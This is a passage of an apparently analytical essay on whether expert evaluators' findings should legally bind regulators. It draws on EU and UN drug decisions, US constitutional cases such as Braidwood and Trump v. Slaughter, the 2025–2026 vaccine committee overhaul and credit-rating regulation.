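The Commission had less success with Orphacol, a treatment for two rare liver disorders. The EMA's committee supported it in December 2010 and again in April 2011 (PharmaTimes, *EU Court throws out Commission “no” to orphan drug*, 2013). The Commission refused a licence because it doubted that the company could rely on past medical use instead of new trials. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013, holding that more than ten years of established use could be enough (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision*, 2013). Because the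 dispute was about law, it is weak evidence of whether the Commission would reject the committee's science.

The Commission also has few chances to disagree, because companies often withdraw weak applications before the experts give an opinion. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied 47 applications that failed at the committee stage between 2021 and 2025. Companies withdrew 31 of them after a negative assessment, and the committee issued negative opinions on the other 16. The Commission therefore sees mostly favourable opinions on medicines that a company, a patient group and an expert committee all support.

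### Votes under the UN drug treaties

Two UN treaties divide the work between experts and governments more explicitly. The World Health Organization (WHO) evaluates a drug through a committee of experts, and the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on whether to control it. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, the WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but states may still weigh economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors before they vote. The US Congress had adopted a similar rule a few months earlier, under which the Attorney General makes the final decision.

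The 1961 Single Convention has no such phrase, but it limits the UN commission to accepting or rejecting a WHO recommendation on scheduling a drug, without substituting a different one. Decisions under the 1961 treaty need a simple majority of those voting, while those under the 1971 treaty need two-thirds of all members, or 36 states, so under the latter an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

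In most votes, the WHO recommends control of a new synthetic opioid or stimulant, and the states agree with little or no opposition. In 2015 the WHO opposed a Chinese proposal to control ketamine, an essential anaesthetic in countries with few hospitals, and the UN commission postponed the decision.

Cannabis was the exception. In January 2019 the WHO issued six recommendations on cannabis and related substances, and the states put off voting until December 2020. They accepted the first, to remove cannabis from the 1961 treaty's Schedule IV, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. Schedule IV lists especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. The states rejected recommendations to bring THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, under the 1961 treaty (23 votes to 28), to delete the entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures (24 to 27), and to exempt cannabidiol preparations with no more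 than 0.2 per cent THC (6 to 43).

Governments followed one of the WHO's six recommendations on cannabis, or one in four if one counts only the votes on them. Neither figure measures what governments thought of the WHO's science, because states could reject the other five recommendations without contradicting a medical finding. Some opponents feared that loosening the controls would suggest that cannabis had become safe. Some governments that allowed cannabidiol still objected to the proposal on it, partly because they thought the treaty did not control it.

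The review of the coca leaf ended without a vote. Coca is the source of cocaine, and people in the Andes have chewed the leaf for thousands of years. Bolivia asked for a review in 2023, hoping the UN would loosen the controls. In late 2025 the WHO's experts recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty, mainly because it is easy to extract cocaine from it. The treaty allows control of a substance that people can convert into a controlled drug, so the experts did not need to find that chewing the leaf was dangerous. States can act only on a WHO recommendation, so those that favoured a change had nothing to vote for. Follow rates leave out this case, as they leave out HHS's veto, even though the experts had their greatest influence there.

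### How much agreement to expect anyway

Two bodies can agree often without either influencing the other. Suppose HHS and DEA each independently put a random 98 per cent of new street drugs in Schedule I. They would both choose Schedule I in 96.04 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.98) and both choose something else in 0.04 per cent (0.02 × 0.02), so they would agree about 96 per cent of the time. Real officials read the same studies, so they would agree more than this even if the law gave HHS no power.

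Chance plays a smaller part in the FDA's record, because the agency and its panels both decide against drugs fairly often. Panels supported 69 per cent of new drugs, and the FDA had approved 63 per cent one year after the vote. Two bodies deciding independently at those rates would agree about 55 per cent of the time, but the FDA and its panels agreed 86 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that was achieved, is about 0.69. The FDA's 86 per cent may therefore be better evidence that advisers and regulator respond to the same facts than 96 per cent would be in scheduling.

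Making advice legally binding changes the outcome only when the regulator would have preferred a different one. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the regulator and the expert body would choose the same outcome anyway, and *y* the share of the remaining cases in which the regulator gives way. The follow rate is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*y*. If *a* is 96 per cent, a regulator that always gives way has a follow rate of 100 per cent, and one that never does has a rate of 96 per cent. In 84 cases, that is a difference of about three decisions. An auditor who found that all 84 decisions matched the advice would therefore learn whether the regulator gives way almost entirely from those three cases.

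An evaluation body and a regulator can agree even when a hearing is contested. Researchers and campaigners fought DEA's plan to put the psychedelic drugs DOI and DOC in Schedule I. Scientists use DOI to study how the brain responds to serotonin. The judge's decision in DEA's *Scheduling of DOI and DOC* (2025) records that the medical literature contained no documented human use of DOI and no reports of deaths, and that HHS knew of no reports that either drug caused physical dependence. The judge still recommended Schedule I, which both HHS, the evaluation body, and DEA, the regulator, had supported throughout.

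### When the evaluator follows the regulator

An agency and its expert adviser can also agree because the adviser followed the agency. In the mid-1980s DEA moved to put MDMA in Schedule I, over the objections of psychiatrists who had used it in therapy, and HHS agreed. Lester Grinspoon, a psychiatrist at Harvard, challenged the rule in court, arguing in part that HHS had not really evaluated the drug. The record in *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987) supported him on the facts. HHS had not consulted outside medical organisations or the FDA's own panel on drug abuse, and in Marks's account, which The Regulatory Review summarises, it "merely repeated" DEA's conclusions.

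The appeals court sent the case back for a different reason. DEA had treated the lack of FDA approval as proof that MDMA had no accepted medical use. DEA reconsidered and returned the drug to Schedule I in 1988. A tally would count MDMA as a case in which the regulator followed its experts, although the experts had adopted the regulator's position.

Roughly the reverse happened with marijuana. Luli Akinfiresoye, the DEA pharmacologist, testified that the agency had not done its own eight-factor analysis before the Justice Department proposed Schedule III in 2024. She and her colleagues wrote an unofficial one that December because the proposal "had gaps in data", according to High Times. If only one body has done the analysis, agreement between the two is not a second opinion, in MDMA's case or marijuana's, though defenders of binding findings may see no problem with relying on one analysis.

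### A comparison that would isolate legal force

To measure the effect of making advice binding, a researcher would need to know what the regulator wanted before it saw the advice. For example, DEA staff could write down their preferred schedule before opening HHS's letter. The researcher would then take only the cases in which the regulator's preference and the advice differed, and compare how often the regulator followed the advice when it was binding and when it was not. The evaluators, the regulator and the type of question would have to stay the same. The follow-rate studies cannot make this comparison, because every FDA vote is advisory and the 2026 auditors counted only cases in which the law required HHS's evaluation.

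No one appears to have published such a comparison, though American hydropower licensing looks like a promising place to make one. A researcher could compare the conditions that the Interior Department proposed with those that reached the licences, before and after the *Escondido* ruling of 1984, and check whether the department asked for more once it could insist on its conditions. FERC must negotiate over fish measures proposed by state wildlife agencies but not over those proposed by tribes. Comparing similar measures from the two groups would help to show how much the stronger duty to negotiate adds, if the researcher allowed for the agencies' larger staffs and budgets.

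The closest available evidence on whether binding force matters is a handful of open disagreements about drugs. HHS opposed permanent control of TFMPP and kratom, and DEA gave way both times. British ministers, who were free to reject their council's advice, banned khat and nitrous oxide against it. This is the pattern one would expect if binding force matters, but it rests on four cases from two countries. Critics had also drawn attention to the overruled advice in the British cases, whereas disputes in which a minister quietly gave way are much harder to find.

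## Constitutional limits on giving experts the last word

Constitutional law limits legislators' power to make expert findings final, because a conclusion that nobody can overrule is an exercise of public power. American judges ask who appointed the experts and who can overrule or dismiss them. European judges ask how much discretion the experts have and whether an institution named in the EU treaties takes responsibility for the result.

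### Officers and advisers

Under the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, the President must nominate the most senior federal officials, called principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without the Senate. An inferior officer generally works under the direction of someone the Senate has confirmed. People without significant legal authority, including advisers, are not officers, and the Clause does not restrict how they get their posts.

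Advisory experts raise no problem under the Appointments Clause, whoever chooses them. If a statute makes their conclusions binding, they may become officers of the United States, who must either be confirmed by the Senate or answer to a superior who was.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to technical experts in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). Panels of administrative patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, can cancel patents that the Patent and Trademark Office should not have granted. One panel ruled against a patent belonging to Arthrex, a maker of surgical devices. Only the patent judges could rehear a case, so no Senate-confirmed official could correct their decisions. Five of the nine justices held that this was too much power for inferior officers. An appeal to a court did not solve the problem, because the officers' superior has to be inside the executive branch.

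The Court kept the panels and let their judges serve without Senate confirmation. It also let the head of the Patent Office, a Senate-confirmed official, review any panel decision and replace it. The head does not have to use this power, so the experts can still decide almost every case.

### *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 unpaid experts, began as an adviser. It grades services such as cancer screening by how certain it is that they do more good than harm. Insurers could ignore the grades until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most insurers to cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. More than forty services have one of these grades.

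Braidwood Management, a Texas company with its own health plan, did not want to cover all the preventive services recommended by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force. It argued that the Task Force's members now had so much power that the President had to nominate them and the Senate had to confirm them. A trial court and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed. The statute calls the Task Force "independent" and shields its members from political pressure "to the extent practicable". The Fifth Circuit thought that the health Secretary, a political appointee, could not supervise such a panel.

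In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion treated the Task Force's members as officers because their grades had become binding, but held that they were inferior officers because the Secretary can control them. He can dismiss any member at will, and he can stop a recommendation before it takes effect, since insurers have at least a year before they must cover a newly recommended service. During that year, he can direct that the recommendation is not in effect, or he can ask the Task Force to withdraw it and, if any members refuse, replace them.

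Kavanaugh took "independent" to mean mainly independent of the hospitals, universities and professional associations that the members come from. Even if the word also meant independent of political pressure, he wrote, it would protect only the drafting of recommendations. He compared the members to administrative judges, who reach their own decisions, which their superiors can then review.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, thought the majority had turned an independent panel into a subordinate one. No single law lets the Secretary appoint the members. The government had pieced that power together from a 1999 statute, which required an agency director to "convene" the panel, and a 1966 plan that transferred the functions of the Public Health Service to the Secretary. Thomas found this too unclear to displace the default rule of presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.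 He also noted that the agency's website had described the Task Force's work as needing no approval from the department.

Thomas's account of what Congress wanted is plausible, since it makes little sense to shield a panel from political pressure and then let a politician dismiss its members. But his reading would not have protected them either, because he thought the President could dismiss them at will. No justice defended a panel that no politically accountable official could control. The Secretary's control had practical effects within two weeks of the ruling, when the department postponed the Task Force's next meeting.

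Part of the majority's reasoning does not fit licensing well. Braidwood had objected that the Secretary could block an A or B grade but could not force the Task Force to award one. The majority replied partly that withholding a grade regulates nobody, because insurers can still cover the service. In licensing, a refusal stops a company from selling its product, so a panel with a veto would restrict a private business with no superior able to overrule it. The majority also held that a superior need not be able to compel a subordinate to act. That helps defenders of a veto, but the precedents the majority cited were about starting investigations and about initial decisions that someone else could reverse.

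American drug scheduling avoids the problem because the health Secretary, whose findings bind the DEA, is a Senate-confirmed member of the cabinet. The Secretaries who set conditions on hydropower licences are too. Congress can make findings binding in this way, but a political appointee then issues them and may overrule the scientists, as happened with kratom in 2018.

### Evaluators outside government

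The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which coal producers made proposals that a government agency could approve, reject or change.

The Court followed the second case in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for groups such as poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, projects the fund's expenses and compiles the companies' revenue estimates. Dividing the projected expenses by the companies' total projected revenue gives the share of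 its revenue that each company must pay. That share was 25.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2022.

As SCOTUSblog recounts, the Fifth Circuit had called the payments a "misbegotten tax". The court held that Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company were unconstitutional together, even if neither was alone. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Kagan's majority opinion described the company's projections as non-binding advice. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. If the FCC does not change the required share within 14 days of publishing it, the rules treat it as approved.

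Deemed adoption can therefore be lawful even when the adviser is private, at least if the agency reviews the figures first. If a private laboratory's results decided whether a product could go on sale, and nobody in government could revise them, the arrangement would be much closer to the one in *Carter Coal*. The laboratory would be exercising government power without supervision, even if, unlike the coal producers, it did not compete with the companies it judged.

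Appeals courts disagree about how much supervision is enough. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 lets a private non-profit body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly protects consumers and competition, oversees the Authority. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in November 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to and change the Authority's rules.

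Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana challenged the amended horseracing safety law in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which in December 2025 upheld it for the second time. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that HISA's amended rulemaking provisions were lawful but its enforcement provisions were not. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and in June 2026 it reached essentially the same conclusion (Thornton, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*, 2026). The law firm FBT Gibbons writes in *Off to the Races* (2026) that the court saw enforcement as executive power in private hands without adequate federal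 oversight. The firm expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

The timing of the FTC's control may explain the difference. The FTC can change a rule before anyone has to obey it, but by the time it reviews a penalty, the Authority has already investigated and charged someone. If the Fifth Circuit is right, a private evaluator that only reports results is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one that also chooses whom to inspect and imposes fines.

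### Dismissing independent commissioners

Until 2026 Congress could also protect expert officials by putting them on a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. Because the Constitution gives that power to the President, he concluded, the President must be able to dismiss those who exercise it. He also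 doubted that independence produced neutral government by experts, because officials protected from the President tend to become more responsive to Congress.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress and successive Presidents had been creating such commissions since 1887 because some decisions, such as those on nuclear energy and chemical hazards, should depend on expertise and not just on who is in office. Justice Gorsuch answered in a concurring opinion that even technical experts who make policy nearly always have to trade off competing values.

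The decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* invalidated the limits on removing FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Roberts wrote that it did not resolve the status of officials who were not before the Court, and he treated the Federal Reserve separately because of its distinct history. In another ruling, the Court held that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor the chance to argue her case before dismissing her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Commissioners of the hydropower regulator FERC have the same statutory protection that FTC commissioners had. That protection probably won't survive a challenge, because FERC issues licences.

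Roberts left more room for bodies that exercise no executive power. He wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could probably protect the members of a body that tested products and published the results from dismissal, especially if the body reported to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does. That protection would be much less secure if the results bound a regulator, because binding force turned the Task Force's advisers into officers. American law therefore makes it hard to give experts both protection from dismissal and the power to bind the government.

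As a middle course, Congress might protect evaluators from dismissal without cause, provided that a Senate-confirmed official could overrule them. The patent judges in *Arthrex* kept this protection because a superior could review their decisions. The Court has previously allowed it for some inferior officers, and Slaughter was a principal officer. But Roberts wrote that everyone under the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, which makes the exception for inferior officers look less secure.

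### Delegation in the European Union

The EU has no Appointments Clause, and its main limit on giving experts the last word comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), a case under the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to even out the cost of imported scrap and left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the High Authority told the Court of Justice that it had adopted the bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them.

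In *Meroni*, the Court annulled the decision. It held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it could check the results against objective criteria. The institution could not delegate wide discretion, because that would transfer policy choices and responsibility for them to the delegate. Lawyers often cite *Meroni* to explain why the EU's medicines and chemicals agencies give opinions on licences while the Commission makes the final decisions.

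In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12), decided in January 2014, the Court relaxed the rule. The case concerned short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. A 2012 regulation lets an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), restrict short selling in an emergency. Britain argued that deciding whether there was an emergency required the kind of discretion that *Meroni* ruled out.

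The Court disagreed because the regulation limits what ESMA can do. ESMA may act only if a threat to financial markets or financial stability has effects across borders and national authorities have failed to deal with it. It must first consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the whole financial system, and a restriction lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it. The Court added that EU legislators had created ESMA, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*, and that the treaties let judges review agencies' actions. ESMA still has to decide how serious a threat is, so agencies may now have some discretion if the conditions for using it are specific.

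The limit still applies to the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. Under EU law, the Board's plan for a failing bank can take effect only if neither the Commission nor the Council objects within 24 hours. On 6 June 2017 the ECB concluded that the Spanish bank Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail. By the next morning the Board had adopted a plan that wiped out the shareholders and sold the bank to Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed it that same morning.

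Former investors sued the Single Resolution Board. The General Court rejected their case in 2022, but the Commission appealed because it thought the court should not have heard it at all. In *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (C-551/22 P), decided in June 2024, the Court of Justice agreed. Deciding whether and how to rescue or wind up a bank involves wide discretion, and under *Meroni* the Board could not exercise it alone. The plan had legal effect only because the Commission had endorsed it, so the investors should have sued the Commission.

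The ruling makes clear who is responsible, but the Commission had only hours to examine the plan. If judges expected the Commission to scrutinise a bank rescue as closely as the chromium trioxide authorisation, one night would rarely be enough time.

### Which designs survive

| Design | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation or a duty to answer | Lawful, because advisers are not officers | Lawful, but the regulator must check the advice |
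| Deemed adoption | Lawful if the regulator can revise the proposal in time | Lawful if the institution that can object answers for the decision in court |
| Binding finding | Lawful if a Senate-confirmed official makes the finding or can overrule it | Probably lawful for technical questions with specific criteria |
| Required recommendation | Lawful from Senate-confirmed officials, such as the Federal Reserve's board | Lawful from national authorities, as in bank licensing |
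| Veto | Lawful for Senate-confirmed officials, doubtful for a panel that nobody can overrule | Doubtful for an agency unless the criteria are as specific as ESMA's |

The US constitutional limits leave room for binding expert findings because a superior's power of review can be narrow. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the judges of a Coast Guard appeals court were inferior officers. A higher military court could reverse them on the law, but it could not reopen the facts if competent evidence supported them. The Court considered this supervision sufficient, partly because another official could remove the judges from their posts without cause. Congress could probably make evaluators' factual findings final on similar terms, as long as a Senate-confirmed official could dismiss the evaluators.

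## What happens to evaluators whose word binds

Giving experts' conclusions legal force may change the experts, because anyone who wants a different decision then has a reason to replace or influence the people who make it. A minister can replace the members of an evaluation body, and a company can hire them, fund their research or pay for their opinion. Defenders of binding findings reply that advisers come under the same pressure. British ministers were free to ignore David Nutt's council, for example, and dismissed him anyway. American vaccine policy and credit ratings are good tests, because the evaluators in both began as advisers and their conclusions acquired legal force later.

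### How a vaccine committee's votes take effect

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts, has advised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. Working groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and the CDC's Director adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Several laws depend on the result, as federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

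| Programme | Effect of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Private health insurance | Most plans must cover the vaccine free of charge once the Director has adopted the recommendation |
| Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes | States must cover recommended vaccines |
| Veterans' health care | Benefits include the vaccines on the adult schedule |
| Vaccines for Children | The health Secretary must buy the vaccines on a list that the committee establishes |

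The committee's power is greatest in the Vaccines for Children programme, which Congress created in 1993. The programme gives free vaccines to children who are uninsured, on Medicaid, or American Indian or Alaska Native, and to some whose insurance does not cover vaccination. About half of American children qualify. The committee votes on whether to recommend a vaccine, then votes separately on whether to put it on the programme's list, for which ages and in how many doses. The statute requires the Secretary to buy what is on the list and does not mention approval by the Director. This goes further than a binding scientific finding, because the committee also decides what the government must buy.

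The government disputes that the committee's recommendations are binding. Its lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) wrote in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that recommendations "bind no one until the Director adopts them". That is accurate for private insurance, but they acknowledge in the same motion that Vaccines for Children buys from a list the committee establishes.

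### A new committee

On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the committee. He had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). He named the first replacements two days later.

That month the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it withdrew the routine recommendation for COVID vaccines and left the choice to patients and their doctors. It also advised against giving children under four the combined injection for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). The members first voted to keep the combined injection on the Vaccines for Children list,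 which would have let poorer children get it free while private insurers no longer had to pay for it. They reversed that vote the next day. In December they voted 8 to 3 to end routine hepatitis B vaccination of newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus.

Kennedy also acted without the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting Director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, on the advice of three officials from other health agencies. The committee's votes were therefore not the only way to change policy, even after Kennedy had appointed its members.

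### The courts and the states

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 of the 15 members and all the new committee's votes. He reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to mention the committee in so many statutes if the CDC could change the schedule without it. The legal force of the committee's advice therefore limited the Secretary, even though it also gave him a reason to replace the members.

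Murphy applied the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balanced membership to the appointments. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had usually taken about two years and included a public call for candidates, but Kennedy's department had taken less than four months.

The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained what authorised that remedy, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The judges also asked how a committee's membership alone could injure the doctors who sued. The doctors' lawyer cited Vaccines for Children as a possible case where a committee vote has legal effect without the Director, according to *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*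 by Malone and Malone, one of whom, Robert Malone, is a suspended member. If the court accepts that argument, the committee's binding power would make its membership easier to challenge.

Meanwhile the committee cannot meet. It had cancelled three meetings by mid-November, and its next is due in late February 2027 (Jaxen, *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*). The CDC asked for new nominations at the end of October. The government says any committee Kennedy appoints will end up back in court, but experts interviewed by The Guardian said nothing stops him from following the proper procedure (UA.News, *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*).

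The delay affects patients because insurers are legally required to cover a vaccine only if the committee recommends it. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Ron Kroening, who is 63 and has asthma, paid $40 for it because the committee had not recommended it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* explains that a recommendation in December 2026 could oblige insurers to pay from January 2028, but one in January 2027 would push the date to January 2029. Insurers may choose to pay earlier. In some states pharmacists also cannot give a vaccine that the committee has not recommended.

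Some states have stopped relying on the committee. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice. California also tied insurance coverage to the federal recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025, and let its health department update them. Attorneys general from fourteen states challenged the federal changes in court in February 2026, and New York joined them in the autumn, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, which has sought to join the doctors' case on the opposing side. A legislature can withdraw the legal force it gave to an outside body's advice, but only after the body has changed, and families in states that do not act have no such protection.

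### The preventive-services panel

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, whose grades determine which screening tests insurers must cover for free, changed more slowly. In the *Braidwood* case in June 2025, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Health Secretary could dismiss its members. Kennedy's department then cancelled meetings and removed the panel's leaders in May 2026. Kennedy named eight new members on 17 September, as KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* reported.

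Most earlier members were primary care doctors, but the new ones include radiologists, gastroenterologists and cardiologists. *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members* (Stein, 2026) reported fears that specialists would recommend too many mammograms and colonoscopies, which can lead to false alarms and risky biopsies. Members who perform such tests could also have a financial interest in giving them a top grade. The department had released no information about the new members' conflicts of interest. It is still unknown whether the grades will change.

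### Whether legal force invites the pressure

*A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, argues that the vaccine committee's influence "also made ACIP a powerful lever" for Kennedy. The committee had controlled the Vaccines for Children list for more than thirty years, under Secretaries of both parties, before Kennedy dismissed all its members, which suggests that its legal force was not enough by itself to prompt the dismissal.

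Purely advisory panels have been treated in much the same way. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the EPA has repeatedly dismissed its science advisers. A second vaccine panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024, and Kennedy was looking for new members for it in August 2026 (Roll Call, *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee*, 2026). These cases support the defenders of binding findings, since limiting an evaluation body to advice does not seem to protect it from dismissal.

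Dismissing a panel has greater consequences when its decisions have legal force. An official who replaces an advisory panel gets a more favourable opinion, but could have made the same decision without one. Replacing the binding vaccine committee can change what insurers owe and what the government buys, sometimes without any further decision that an official would have to answer for. It also matters more when a binding panel stops working. The binding committee's gap left some people without insurance cover, while the National Vaccine Advisory Committee's long gap left nobody without it.

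### Credit ratings as legal requirements

Credit ratings are a better test of commercial pressure. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with triple-A as the top grade. In 1975 the SEC required stockbroking firms to hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, a status it at first gave to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators then wrote ratings into their rules. From 2001, a bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A securities backed by such loans.

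Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, argued in "The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?" (1999) that a credit rating agency that sells only information must be right, or investors will stop using it. Once rules reward a good rating, a borrower will pay for one even if it gives investors no new information, because it lowers the cost of owning the bond. Partnoy called this selling "regulatory licenses" and thought it explained why agencies were so profitable although their ratings often lagged behind market prices. In 2001, the main agencies still rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment four days before it went bankrupt.

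Others replied that agencies prospered because investors needed help with ever more complicated bonds. In "Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?" (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found a way to separate the two explanations. A Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, was already rating American companies when the SEC gave it official status in 2003. Afterwards, companies paid 0.39 percentage points less interest for each notch by which Dominion's rating was higher than the other agencies' ratings. Investors could see Dominion's ratings before 2003, so the change probably came from their new legal effect. This supports Partnoy's view that agencies sell a legal benefit, but it does not show that they relaxed their standards to sell more of it.

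Credit rating agencies had a reason to give higher ratings once the companies they rated were paying them. Investors had once paid for ratings by subscription, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. In "Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?" (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged borrowers. When S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match, mostly for bonds that would bring it larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. The conflict of interest therefore did not depend on the SEC's 1975 rule, although bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s. Legal force probably made the conflict worse by giving borrowers more to gain from a high rating.

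The conflict was sharpest for mortgage securities, because a few large banks brought the agencies most of the business and could take it to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, but also flawed models, too few staff and weak oversight. Downgrades on that scale do not prove bias, since house prices also fell much further than the models allowed.

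Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards. Banks must now judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. They calculate the capital required for most mortgage securities with a formula based on the underlying loans, the share in arrears and the losses other investors would absorb first. Money market fund managers must decide that each investment carries minimal credit risk. These rules took legal force away from ratings but gave more of the judgement to firms that benefit from a favourable answer. Ratings remain influential. When the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds in 2020, it generally required an investment-grade rating.

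### Safeguards

Fixed terms have done little to protect evaluators from politicians. Members of the vaccine committee served overlapping terms of up to four years, which normally kept any one Secretary from appointing all of them, but Kennedy removed them before their terms ended. A term protects a member only if the law also restricts dismissal, and the Supreme Court has made such restrictions much harder to defend.

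Appointment rules have had more effect, because a judge can enforce them after a dismissal. Kennedy's appointees are not voting because of the balance requirement. But advisers whom the EPA removed in 2021 brought a similar challenge and lost. The government also warns that Murphy's approach would have judges approving the credentials of advisers throughout the government. A rule about who may nominate candidates would need less judgement from a court. The EPA must choose its pesticide panel from nominees of two science agencies, so an Administrator who dismissed the whole panel still could not pick the replacements freely.

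Conflict-of-interest rules seem to have limited commercial pressure. A House committee reported in 2000 that four of the eight vaccine committee members who voted for a rotavirus vaccine in 1998 had ties to companies developing rival versions. The manufacturer withdrew that vaccine in 1999 after some infants developed a bowel obstruction. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of members reporting conflicts fell from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Kennedy still gave industry influence as his reason for dismissing the members, so the fall in reported conflicts did not protect the committee from political pressure.

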